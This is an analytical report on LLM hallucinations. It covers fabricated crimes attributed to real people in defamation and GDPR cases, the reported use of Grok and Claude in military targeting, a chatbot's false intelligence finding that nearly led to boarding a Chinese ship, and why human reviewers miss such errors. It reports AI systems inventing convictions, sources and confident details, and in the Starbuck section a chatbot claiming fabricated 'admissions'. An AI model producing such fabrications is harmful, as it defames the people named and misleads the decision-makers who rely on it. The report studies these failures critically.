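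Finally, the public scores come from tests of public models. A government version may be older, use different search tools or have different instructions. Instructions alone can change the results drastically. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA more than tripled when a prompt told it to guess. A ministry that told its chatbot always to be helpful and never to refuse could get a much less reliable system than the one on the leaderboard, even with the same model.

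## False statements about individuals

The public tests mostly ask about subjects such as law and medicine, but much intelligence and security work starts with a person's name. People are a hard subject for an LLM because most private citizens appear in few public documents or none, so the singleton rate for facts about them is high. But a model is trained on so many biographies that it can still invent a birthplace, a career and a criminal record for someone it has little or no information about.

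Shared names add to the problem. If a city has 500 men with the same first name and surname, spread evenly over 50 birth years, an analyst who knows the name and year still has about ten candidates. A criminal record that turns up in a search could belong to any of them. Names from other alphabets are even harder to match because their spellings vary. Officials and journalists write the Arabic name Muhammad as Mohammed, Mohamed or Mohamad, so a database can list one man as two people. A search broad enough to find every spelling will also return other men.

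A model can also merge two people who appear in the same story. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* describes how a chatbot presented a longtime court reporter as a criminal by mixing him up with the cases he had covered. Something similar may have happened to James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative and whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. Keene is suing Google and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), alleges that one of its AI Overviews stated in June 2026 that he "is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina". That description fits Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer whom Keene befriended in prison on the FBI's behalf. If the summary did confuse the two men, anyone who checked the claim would find a real prisoner serving that sentence, which makes the error harder to spot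 than pure invention.

### What the tests on people measured

PersonQA is an OpenAI test made up of questions about people and publicly available facts. Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. It presents the rise as a sign that newer models were getting worse, but OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, and o4-mini is the smaller model, so the increase from 33% to 48% is not a trend over time. OpenAI explained o3's result by saying that the model made more claims overall, and so got more right as well as more wrong. It is unclear whether the percentages are shares of all questions or only of those the models tried to answer.

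All three models are now history, and OpenAI described the test behind its 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra too briefly for a comparison with them.

xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a test on FActScore, a public benchmark with 500 biography questions. xAI measured hallucination as the percentage of claims in each answer that contained a major or minor error, averaged over all answers. Under that rule, a biography with one error in ten claims scores 10%, whether the error is a wrong graduation year or an invented murder conviction. xAI ran the test with web search switched on, so the result depends on how accurately Grok uses search results as well as on what it learned in training. FActScore's subjects have Wikipedia articles, so a low error rate for them is weak evidence about Grok's accuracy on people without articles, such as a village shopkeeper.

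The model card for Grok 4.6, from August 2026, reports no test of false statements about individuals. SpaceXAI reports rates of 1.7% for Grok 4.6 and 0.98% for the older Grok 4.5 on a general internal test of how often responses to information-seeking questions contain an unsupported or fabricated claim. If those are shares of responses, an office that asked 1,000 such questions a day would get about 17 answers containing such a claim from Grok 4.6 and about 10 from Grok 4.5. The rate for questions about obscure people could be much higher.

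Martin Monperrus, a researcher at the Swedish university KTH, tested 29 models with questions about his own life because he could easily supply reliable answers (*MonperrusBench*, 2026). He then had models look for the errors he had already identified. The best scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of errors a model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The method works because the person described checks the description, but security offices usually can't or won't show a suspect what their software has written.

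### ChatGPT's invented crimes

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Euronews (2025), ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this happened, but ChatGPT correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town. Holmen feared that people would think "there is no smoke without fire", and the correct details would have given a neighbour some reason to believe the false ones.

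The Austrian privacy group noyb took up the case. Its *Complaint* (2025), filed with the Norwegian data protection authority on 20 March that year, argues that OpenAI broke the accuracy rule in the GDPR, the EU data protection law that Norway also applies. The group wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. Breaches can cost a company up to 4% of its global annual turnover.

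ChatGPT had stopped giving the murder story by the time of the complaint. Heise reports that noyb attributed this to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. The same model without a search tool might still produce the story. In 2024, noyb had filed a smaller complaint against OpenAI over a wrong date of birth, and OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. Blocking a name also affects everyone else who shares it.

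OpenAI also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations* quotes a lawyer for noyb who called this "a tiny disclaimer" and insufficient. As far as the public record shows, no regulator has decided in this case whether the warning is enough. The Irish data protection authority took the lead on the complaint in June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in early 2026.

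Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia over another crime that ChatGPT had invented, and lost in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist for the website AmmoLand, had asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. Tedone (2026) recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that several attempts failed before ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary. It described a complaint against Walters, who had nothing to do with the case, for fraud and embezzlement.

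The court gave three reasons, each enough to decide the case. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact, Walters could not show that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover damages. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) highlights OpenAI's warnings about inaccurate output and Riehl's admission that he had not believed the summary. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI, credits the company with leading the industry in reducing hallucinations and working hard to warn users about those that remain.

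Eric Goldman, a law professor, thought the suit was hopeless from the start. But in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), he also notes that the ruling matters well beyond Walters, because it implies that a company that takes steps against hallucination could never have acted with "actual malice". To win a defamation case in American law, public figures have to prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was.

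Riehl is the most important person in the case for a military reader. He was skeptical and was asking about a real document, and no harm followed. A reader in a hurry might believe a false embezzlement charge, and the ruling would then be little comfort to the person accused.

### Google's disclaimers in court

Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, was more successful in Delaware, at least at the first stage of his lawsuit against Google. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI made between August and October 2025. According to one, he had pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment after shooting a man in the leg with a 9mm handgun. According to another, he had falsely claimed to have served in the military. Starbuck alleges that the AI made up all the statements and the sources it gave for them. Google does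 not contend that any of the statements are true.

In December 2023 Starbuck found that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer, Claims Journal (2026) reports. He complained on X and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee wrote to him the same day, but about ten weeks later she told him she had failed to fix the problem and had resigned. His lawyers' letters reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements is dated 14 August.

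Google asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because its products carry warnings about accuracy. Adams refused on 24 July 2026. She had no evidence of what the warnings said or who had seen them, and she noted that the Georgia court had ruled against Walters only after both sides had gathered evidence. Delaware law also doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement. Her decision lets Starbuck look for evidence. At this stage she had to assume that his account was true, and she made no finding that it was.

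Part of that account comes from the AI's own output. Starbuck alleges that its responses included admissions that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 unique users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe an AI he described as a habitual source of falsehoods. Adams let the allegation stand because it was possible. The responses are poor evidence, because a chatbot normally has no access to records of who asked what, and a model can easily make up an exact seven-digit number.

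Google has used the same defence against Keene. According to Mealey's' *Google* (2026), it told a federal judge in January 2026 that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews conveyed facts. The judge let part of the case proceed in September. Keene's amended complaint, filed on 14 October, alleges that the false statements continued until at least late September, long after he had told Google about them. In a case about companies rather than people, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against false claims in AI Overviews. According to Security Management, Google plans to appeal and says the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate.

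Google's argument in the Keene case is awkward to read next to the War Department's launch announcement for GenAI.mil, which presented combining Gemini with Google Search as a way to ensure reliable outputs. The products differ, and lawyers defending a client will use whatever argument is available. Still, a warning label protects the person named only if it stops ordinary readers from believing the statement, and that would also make the statement useless to an analyst.

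### Names in breaking news

On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney. A bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestled a gun away from one of the gunmen. Within hours, Grok's answers to users were misidentifying al Ahmed as Edward Crabtree, a fictitious IT professional.

The name came from an article on what looked like an Australian news site, which included an interview from a hospital bed. Atkinson (2025), in *Website spreads falsehoods about Bondi Beach hero's identity*, found that the site had been created on the day of the attack. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* adds that the picture of the supposed reporter changed each time the page was reloaded. Checking a public register of web addresses was enough to expose the site, and software could do the same before passing a page to a model.

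Grok made other errors that the fake article can't explain. It described the genuine video of al Ahmed as an old clip of a man climbing a palm tree in a car park. IBTimes UK's *Grok Gets Bondi Beach Shooting Wrong* reports that in another reply Grok misidentified al Ahmed and claimed that the man's family, the *Times of Israel* and CNN had confirmed the identification. Grok later posted a correction, but anyone who had acted on the first answer would have had to come back and look for it.

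People made a more dangerous mistake without using Grok. Users searched Facebook for the name of one of the gunmen, found the page of a Sydney man with the same first name and surname, and spread his photograph as that of the killer. Photographs of the two men differ considerably, and the surviving gunman was in hospital in critical condition, so he could not have been the man who then appeared in a video protesting his innocence. A machine's error rate should be compared with the human rate, which can also be high in the first hours after an attack.

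### Why confident detail makes the harm worse

Most readers will find an invented accusation more convincing when it is detailed, even though each added detail makes it less likely to be true by accident. A claim that somebody "had some trouble with the law" invites questions, but one that includes a 9mm handgun, a leg wound and a guilty plea sounds as if the writer has read the court file. A language model can easily invent such details, because the handgun's calibre, for example, only has to be a likely next token.

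When a statement names a source, readers also often assume that somebody has checked it, so they have less reason to open the source themselves. Keene's complaint includes a statement from May 2025 that he was serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia", although by his account the Wikipedia article contained no such claim.

When an AI repeats a false statement, the repetition looks like confirmation. Four of the 22 statements in the Starbuck case, made on four different days, put him at the US Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. A person who asked on each of those days would have been told each time that he was there. Starbuck alleges that one person came to believe the story from a Google tool. Later intelligence reports that copied the claim would also seem to confirm it.

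People may never learn that a model has made a false statement about them. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned that a Google AI Overview had falsely called him a sex offender only when the Sipekne'katik First Nation, near Halifax, confronted him with the summary and cancelled his concert. The summary listed convictions for sexual assault and for luring a child online, CKOM reports. The First Nation apologised publicly, and MacIsaac sued Google in February 2026. He could clear his name and sue because the organisers told him why they had cancelled. If an organiser had instead booked somebody else without telling him, he would not have known the summary existed.

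### Vetting, watchlists and identifying fighters

Armed forces make many decisions about people without telling them the reason. A security officer deciding whether a recruit can hold a clearance might ask a chatbot for background. According to the complaint in the Starbuck case, the AI made up a conviction for violating a restraining order, then said later that day that he posed an unacceptable risk to children because of his "confirmed criminal record". The second statement resembles what a security officer would write, and an officer who saw only that statement could not tell that the conviction was made up.

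SpaceXAI warns that Grok 4.6 is not intended to make high-stakes decisions in areas such as law or finance without human oversight and expert validation. In vetting, the most useful safeguard would be to show the applicant the claim and let them answer it, a chance MacIsaac had by luck. An LLM could still save time by summarising the applicant's completed forms, since the officer can check the summary against them.

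Watchlists offer fewer chances to correct an error, because telling people they are on one may defeat its purpose. The GDPR's accuracy rule doesn't help people on a watchlist, since the regulation excludes national security. There is also often little public text about them.

An intelligence agency can make up for a lack of public text by training a model on private text. In March 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew outlet *Local Call* jointly reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was building an LLM from intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages to answer questions about people under surveillance. Their sources were former officials and a public talk by one of the people involved. According to the report, the model was still being trained in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had since used it. The Israeli military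 declined to answer questions about the model.

Nobody has published an error rate for the Unit 8200 model, so any judgement has to rest on how such models work. Training on intercepted calls should help with dialect and slang, which models trained on written Arabic handle badly. It also adds information about private individuals, though many facts about them would still appear only once. Callers also joke, boast, pass on rumours and use nicknames, so some of the text would be false or misleading. A system that found the relevant recordings and played them to an Arabic speaker would be much safer than one that answered from memory, because the listener could tell from the call whether "the engineer" meant a bomb maker or a lift repairman.

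Even a system with a low error rate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose it searches 100,000 people for members of an armed group, and 100 of them are members. It flags 95 of those 100, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 people. Fewer than 9% of the 1,094 people flagged are members. Its maker could still truthfully advertise about 99% accuracy, because the system classified that share of the 100,000 people correctly.

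If p is the share of true matches in the group, s the share of them that the system finds, and f the share of everyone else that it wrongly links, then the share of flags that are right is:

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The table varies two of these numbers and keeps s at 95%. All the figures are illustrative.

| True matches in 100,000 | Others wrongly linked | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
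|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

The first and last rows describe the same system. It does well when other evidence has already narrowed the search to a group in which one person in ten is a member, but very badly on a whole town. It would do better still in a test on equal numbers of members and non-members, with 99% of its flags correct, but a commander could learn almost nothing from that result about how it would perform on the town.

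An independent second check can correct much of this. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and examines only the 1,094 people already flagged. It would keep about 90 of the 95 members and about 10 of the 999 others, so about 90% of the remaining flags would be right. But if the first system confused two men with the same name, a second model reading the same file is likely to confuse them again. If it repeated even half of the wrong links, only about 15% of the remaining flags would be right.

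The law of war requires an attacker to distinguish civilians from fighters, but in the first row of the table, 999 people who are not members of the group carry the same label as the 95 who are. An LLM could also write a fluent paragraph of reasons for each label. Someone reading a single file would see a plausible case against one person and could not tell from it that about ten out of eleven such cases are false.

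## Military use of language models and the errors on record

That table had to use invented figures because armed forces publish almost nothing about how often their AI systems are wrong. Most of what outsiders know comes from press releases, court filings and news reports that rely on anonymous officials. These sources establish fairly well which language models US forces have and when they got them, but are much vaguer about what the models do. The best-documented case of a chatbot's false finding nearly leading to the use of force involved a Chinese ship, and it rests on a single news story.

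### What US forces have, and since when

US forces tried generative AI, the broader family of systems that includes LLMs, before the Pentagon bought chatbots in bulk. For much of 2024, about 2,500 members of the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit sailed the Pacific on three ships. OODA Loop's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* reports that the unit's intelligence staff used such a tool for the first time to sort foreign intelligence and alert their superiors to local threats. Intelligence analysis was therefore among the military's early uses of generative AI.

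In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon agreed to pay OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to $200 million each for work on advanced AI. These amounts are ceilings, so they are a better guide to the Pentagon's intentions than to its use of AI.

GenAI.mil followed in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Gemini as its only model. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would be added soon. DefenseScoop reports that adding ChatGPT and Grok took almost nine months, and that a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract terms kept Claude out.

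All three models on the portal have cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data. The rating concerns how securely a cloud service stores and processes data, so a model could meet every requirement and still invent a regulation.

The announced uses of the portal are mostly office work. The Pentagon wants the military version of ChatGPT to help with documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work gave travel forms as an example.

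Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 aims for an "AI-first" force. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the strategy covers battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, the memo announcing the strategy promised leading models to all three million staff "at all classification levels". In his speech, Hegseth promised to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic barriers.

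The Pentagon admitted Grok to classified systems in February 2026, about six months before adding it to the portal for unclassified work. Trying the model on memos before using it with secret intelligence would have been more cautious.

The Pentagon also has principles for responsible AI, which require military systems to be traceable, reliable and governable and make personnel responsible for using appropriate judgement. But CNN found that systems and safety procedures vary across the military and the intelligence agencies, and that there is no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Good practice in one command is therefore weak evidence of good practice in another.

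### Other armed forces

Much less is public about other countries' use of LLMs. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reports for Reuters that Chinese researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. A model that learns from another model's answers can learn its mistakes, so Chinese and American systems could repeat some of the same falsehoods. It is unknown whether this has happened in any system that Chinese forces use.

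Opponents of the United States can also use American chatbots. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an actor linked to Iran who was using Claude to build targeting material on the US Navy. Schuler reports that the software could track naval positions from public information and that the material included transponder identifiers for ships and aircraft. The actor also had Claude research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and control systems. Hallucinations in such material would not necessarily protect anyone, because if the model confused a destroyer's identifier with a merchant ship's, the merchant crew would be in danger.

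Israel's military is one of the few reported to have built its own LLM for intelligence. The model was trained on intercepted Palestinian calls, but it is unclear whether the army ever used it. Military Times reports that Ukrainian companies supply the front with semi-autonomous targeting systems for drones, though such drones generally rely on image recognition, not LLMs.

In 2025, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that the Pentagon uses to combine intelligence and manage targets. Britain announced its own partnership with Palantir the same year, to speed up military planning and targeting. As far as the public record shows, neither NATO nor Britain has published an error rate for any LLM it uses in this work.

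### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

The boldest official claim about Grok comes from a lawsuit over air pollution. xAI uses gas turbines to power its data centres near Southaven, Mississippi, and the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, has asked a court to stop the company from running them without air permits. The number of turbines at Southaven grew from 18 in the summer of 2025 to 57 by June 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The Justice Department took xAI's side. Stan (2026), in *xAI's polluting turbines are 'vital' to war, DOJ argues*, and Terrill (2026), in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*, both report its argument that national security depends on the data centres. (Operation Epic Fury is the American name for the 2026 campaign against Iran.)

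Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, supported this argument with a sworn statement in June 2026. Stanley credited Grok with helping US forces to use "2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" (Sunil, 2026, *Pentagon officials say Grok was used to fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*). Stanley also listed Grok among four models capable of supporting national security work, and among three products equipped for critical operations in top secret settings.

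The headline goes further than the quotation. "Used to fire" is the outlet's wording, and munitions include bombs as well as missiles. Nothing in the quoted passages indicates that Grok controlled a launch. Helping to strike a target could mean proposing it, summarising the intelligence about it, choosing a weapon, or writing up the order after people had made every decision. A false statement would probably do the most harm in proposing a target or summarising intelligence, because it could put the wrong building on the target list. An invented blast radius could also kill people near a correctly chosen target.

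Stanley offered the figure, which works out to about one target every three minutes for four days, as evidence of efficiency. It doesn't measure accuracy. If planners had misidentified 0.1% of the targets, two strikes would have hit the wrong thing. At 1%, 20 would have, and the figure doesn't rule out a much higher error rate.

The Pentagon also uses a somewhat different model from the public one. It relies on what it calls the Grok Gov Model, a suite of products for federal agencies with features that Stanley says no other leading model has. The public Grok's confusion over airport videos is a good reason to ask for test results from the government version, but it can't replace those results.

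xAI repeated the claim on 12 October 2026, when it told a federal appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". The brief didn't name the conflict. It may look like a second source, but it cites declarations that were already before the lower court. On 23 October the government asked the lower court to declare that the suit can't proceed over its objection, again citing the military's use of Grok, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

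Stanley is in a position to know what the Pentagon uses and would risk prosecution by lying under oath, so the claim that Grok had some part in targeting is credible. But both parties making the claim want the turbines to keep running, which gives them a reason to describe Grok as indispensable. The case is about permits and who may enforce the Clean Air Act, so it is unlikely to produce evidence about how often Grok is wrong.

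### Grok, Claude or both

According to press accounts of the same war, a different model, Claude, played the leading role. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* states that Claude was running inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reported that the attack relied on Anthropic's tools hours after President Trump declared that the government would stop using them.

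These accounts and Stanley's can both be true. The Pentagon can run several models at once, and Stanley counted four. The 96 hours may not have included the first day of the war. Even if they did, another *Wall Street Journal* count says US forces struck more than 3,000 targets in the first days, enough that both models could have been used. One model might also have summarised reports while the other ranked targets.

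However, if Stanley meant that in the opening days Grok did the work that reporters credit to Claude, one of the accounts is wrong. Grok had gained access to classified systems only that month, so a large role on the first day would be surprising but possible. No public document shows which model handled which targets.

Claude's role is also unclear. The Decoder reports about 1,000 suggested targets, whereas Military Times, citing *The Washington Post*, describes software that generated hundreds of strike coordinates in 24 hours and so enabled US forces to hit more than 1,000 targets. Maven also does more than run an LLM, so coordinates produced in Maven may not have come from Claude.

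The uncertainty makes it harder to learn from mistakes. If a strike hits the wrong building, outsiders can't tell whether to examine Grok, Claude, an image classifier or an old database. Public test scores don't help much either, because one model's low hallucination rate is irrelevant if a different model wrote the summary.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false, and a chatbot had produced it. CNN first reported the episode on 18 September, citing four unnamed people familiar with it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

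An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot and asked for an analysis. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN as reporting that the system then "fused together open-source intelligence with secret signals intelligence in government holdings". Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The chatbot concluded from the combined intelligence that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons.

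The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Ynet points out that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. Unlike a chatbot's answer on a screen, the report had no obvious sign that a machine had identified the cargo. It also didn't show any doubt the analyst might have had about that identification.

US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Two of the four sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and one of them, along with a third source, said military planes were in the air. Just before the planned operation, officials looked more closely at the report. They discovered that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the operation did not go ahead.

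Some retellings misreport this last step. The Jerusalem Post says a special operations analyst discovered that the report came from AI. In CNN's text, which Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces at length, the analyst put the report together, and "officials dug deeper" and found the error. This matters because the Post's version suggests that the analysts' own checks worked. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, attributes the phrases "entirely false" and "almost started a war" to CNN's sources in general, but CNN attributed both to one person.

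All of these accounts go back to CNN's, so their number adds no confirmation. Four sources make it unlikely that somebody made the episode up, but they may have learned of it from one another or from the same briefing. "Almost started a war" is one person's judgement, and a boarding might have led only to a diplomatic protest. CNN asked the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific for comment but got no reply. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command, which is responsible for US forces in the Middle East, had not immediately responded to a request from the news agency AFP.

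CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, and none of these accounts identifies it as Grok. It is unlikely to have been GenAI.mil, whose models are cleared only for unclassified data, because the query drew on secret intercepts. A commercial chatbot could have read those intercepts only if somebody had pasted them in or connected it to the files, which would be a serious security breach. A classified government system with access to the databases fits CNN's description better, but this is an inference. Even a government system would not be much reassurance, because a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily fundamentally different from commercial ones.

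The finding was plausible but false, and the report that reached commanders presented it as fact. If the chatbot also stated it as fact, the finding was a hallucination. But the chatbot may have answered that the cargo "could" have nuclear uses, and that doubt may have been lost when the analyst used AI to write the report. The worst error would then have occurred in a step that looked like formatting.

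The cause of the false finding is also unknown. The model may have misread an entry in the manifest, since valves, pumps and special steels can have both civilian and nuclear uses. It may have matched the ship with an intercepted conversation about another vessel. Or the people in the conversation may have been passing on a rumour, which the model repeated. An analyst could catch a misreading by looking at the manifest, and a mistaken match by comparing the ships' registration numbers, but neither check would reveal a rumour. CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying, so even the size of the mistake is unclear. Confusing centrifuge parts with similar industrial parts would be a much smaller error than confusing them with furniture.

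Shipments of nuclear weapons components are extremely rare. As with the search for members of an armed group, a system that examined thousands of manifests would produce mostly false alarms even if it seldom made a mistake. Someone should therefore have checked the original documents before anyone prepared to board. Shen Yi, a researcher at Fudan University, told *Global Times* that AI's advantages create risks when speed comes before verification. *Global Times* has an obvious interest in publicizing American blunders, but judging by CNN's account, the criticism is fair.

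### The school in Minab

A far deadlier error in the same war appears to have had a different cause. In late February 2026, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southeastern Iran. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed, and Sunil gives at least 175 dead, most of them children. US investigators considered American forces likely responsible.

The Decoder summarises a *Los Angeles Times* investigation that traced the strike to old data. US intelligence had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, but it had since become a school. In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. *The New York Times* reported that the imagery was seven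 years old.

The central database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some of the target data was 10 or 20 years old, so outdated target lists were a danger before any LLM was available to process them.

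No published evidence shows that an LLM hallucinated anything about the school. If a model in Maven did propose the building, it may have accurately copied outdated information from the database. In that case, neither asking the model the same question repeatedly nor checking its citations would have caught the error, and a model that never invented facts would have been no safer.

It isn't known whether AI helped choose this target. Claude was reportedly running in Maven, but a model that helped produce a long list of targets did not necessarily produce every entry. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Newsweek wrote in November that press reports citing US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, along with outdated intelligence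 and ignored warnings. The Pentagon had still not released its findings.

People can rely too much on AI even when it does not hallucinate. Staff may have checked a target less carefully because software had presented it. AI may also have allowed commanders to strike more targets in a day than their staff could verify, in which case the software contributed to the deaths even if all its output matched the database. Either would be a reason against using AI in this way, but making the model more factually accurate would not fix the problem.

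Under US doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike. An optional process called target vetting checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence and might have caught the error. Central Command reviewed targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting. Military Times reports that lawmakers asked whether a human had verified the target and were still waiting for an official explanation. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, the programme behind the software, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career field and recalled that by 2017 it was hard to find people to do the work.

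Some targeting experts want to connect the databases and add more AI. Software could, for example, compare each target with Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a person to review. In Minab this could have saved lives if the map showed a school where the database showed a naval facility. However, the system in the Chinese ship case had already combined public information with secret intelligence, and it still produced a false finding. Software that only flags a conflict between two records is much safer than a chatbot that settles the conflict and writes up the answer, because the reviewer sees both records and knows that one is wrong.

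## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Armed forces usually respond to worries about hallucination by promising that a person will check the output, but reviewers can miss errors. Staff reviewed the building in Minab several times, and the database still listed it as a naval facility.

To check a model's output properly, a reviewer needs access to the original source, time to study it, the skill to interpret it, and the authority to stop the action. Suppose a model's summary of drone footage includes the false claim that a warehouse holds rockets. A reviewer who has only the summary can judge little more than whether it is well written. Access to the footage helps little if the reviewer has never learned to interpret it. A skilled analyst with an hour to study the footage may well find the error, but that won't help if nobody is willing to delay the strike.

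Perry (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a US Air Force study of LLMs in military planning, argues that commanders should be able to override, audit and understand a model's output. Perry suggests treating LLMs like junior lieutenants who need constant evaluation. The comparison is fair about the amount of supervision, but a lieutenant who reports that a bridge is down can usually tell his commander how he knows. An LLM asked the same question may give an explanation as false as the original claim. Perry also notes that many commanders prefer an "80 percent" solution now to a perfect one too late, which leaves reviewers less time.

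### Why readers miss false claims

Ordinary software often fails visibly, for example by crashing, leaving a field blank or dating a report to 1900. It can also fail silently, but the same input normally reproduces the fault, so an engineer can trace it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin point out in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that AI errors today are often plausible falsehoods instead of obvious failures. An LLM may also answer correctly when the reviewer repeats the question, which makes the fault harder to trace.

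A junior analyst who doesn't know who owns a ship will tend to write something vague, and an experienced supervisor learns to question vague passages. An LLM can supply an exact name and date that are only guesses, so a supervisor who looks for vagueness will question the wrong passages.

A false statement is harder to find among true ones. If a report contains 20 claims and one is false, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 25% chance of including the false one. Three times out of four, the reviewer will find five correct claims and probably trust the report more. Checking all 20 at three minutes each would take an hour. A longer answer takes more work to check, while its extra detail can make it look better researched. In an early example from programming, the forum Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT because so many contained subtle errors (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending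 the Automation Bias Curve*).

A standard format can hide where a claim came from, as in the Chinese ship case that Lillis and Cohen reported. An ordinary intelligence report need not include the analyst's question or the documents the model received. If a later report had cited the one about the ship, a careful reader could have followed an accurate citation to a real document and still found a false claim about the cargo.

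### Missiles and aircraft

Research on automation bias long predates chatbots. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested an aid for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that a controller can redirect in flight. After about 90 minutes of training, 64 engineering students chose which missile to send to a newly discovered target. Each student did this once with a plain table of options and once with symbols that showed how the computer ranked three candidates. For half the students, the scenario included intelligence that the computer's formula could not account for and that made its recommendation wrong.

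The students decided faster with the aid, but their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. They gave more wrong answers when the recommendation was wrong than when it was right, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 2% of the time. They spent no longer on the wrong recommendations, which suggests that many didn't weigh the conflicting intelligence. The test was small and done on paper, and the scenario with extra intelligence may have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain caution that the results don't establish cause and effect, but in response they planned a prototype that would list the missiles that could reach the target without recommending one.

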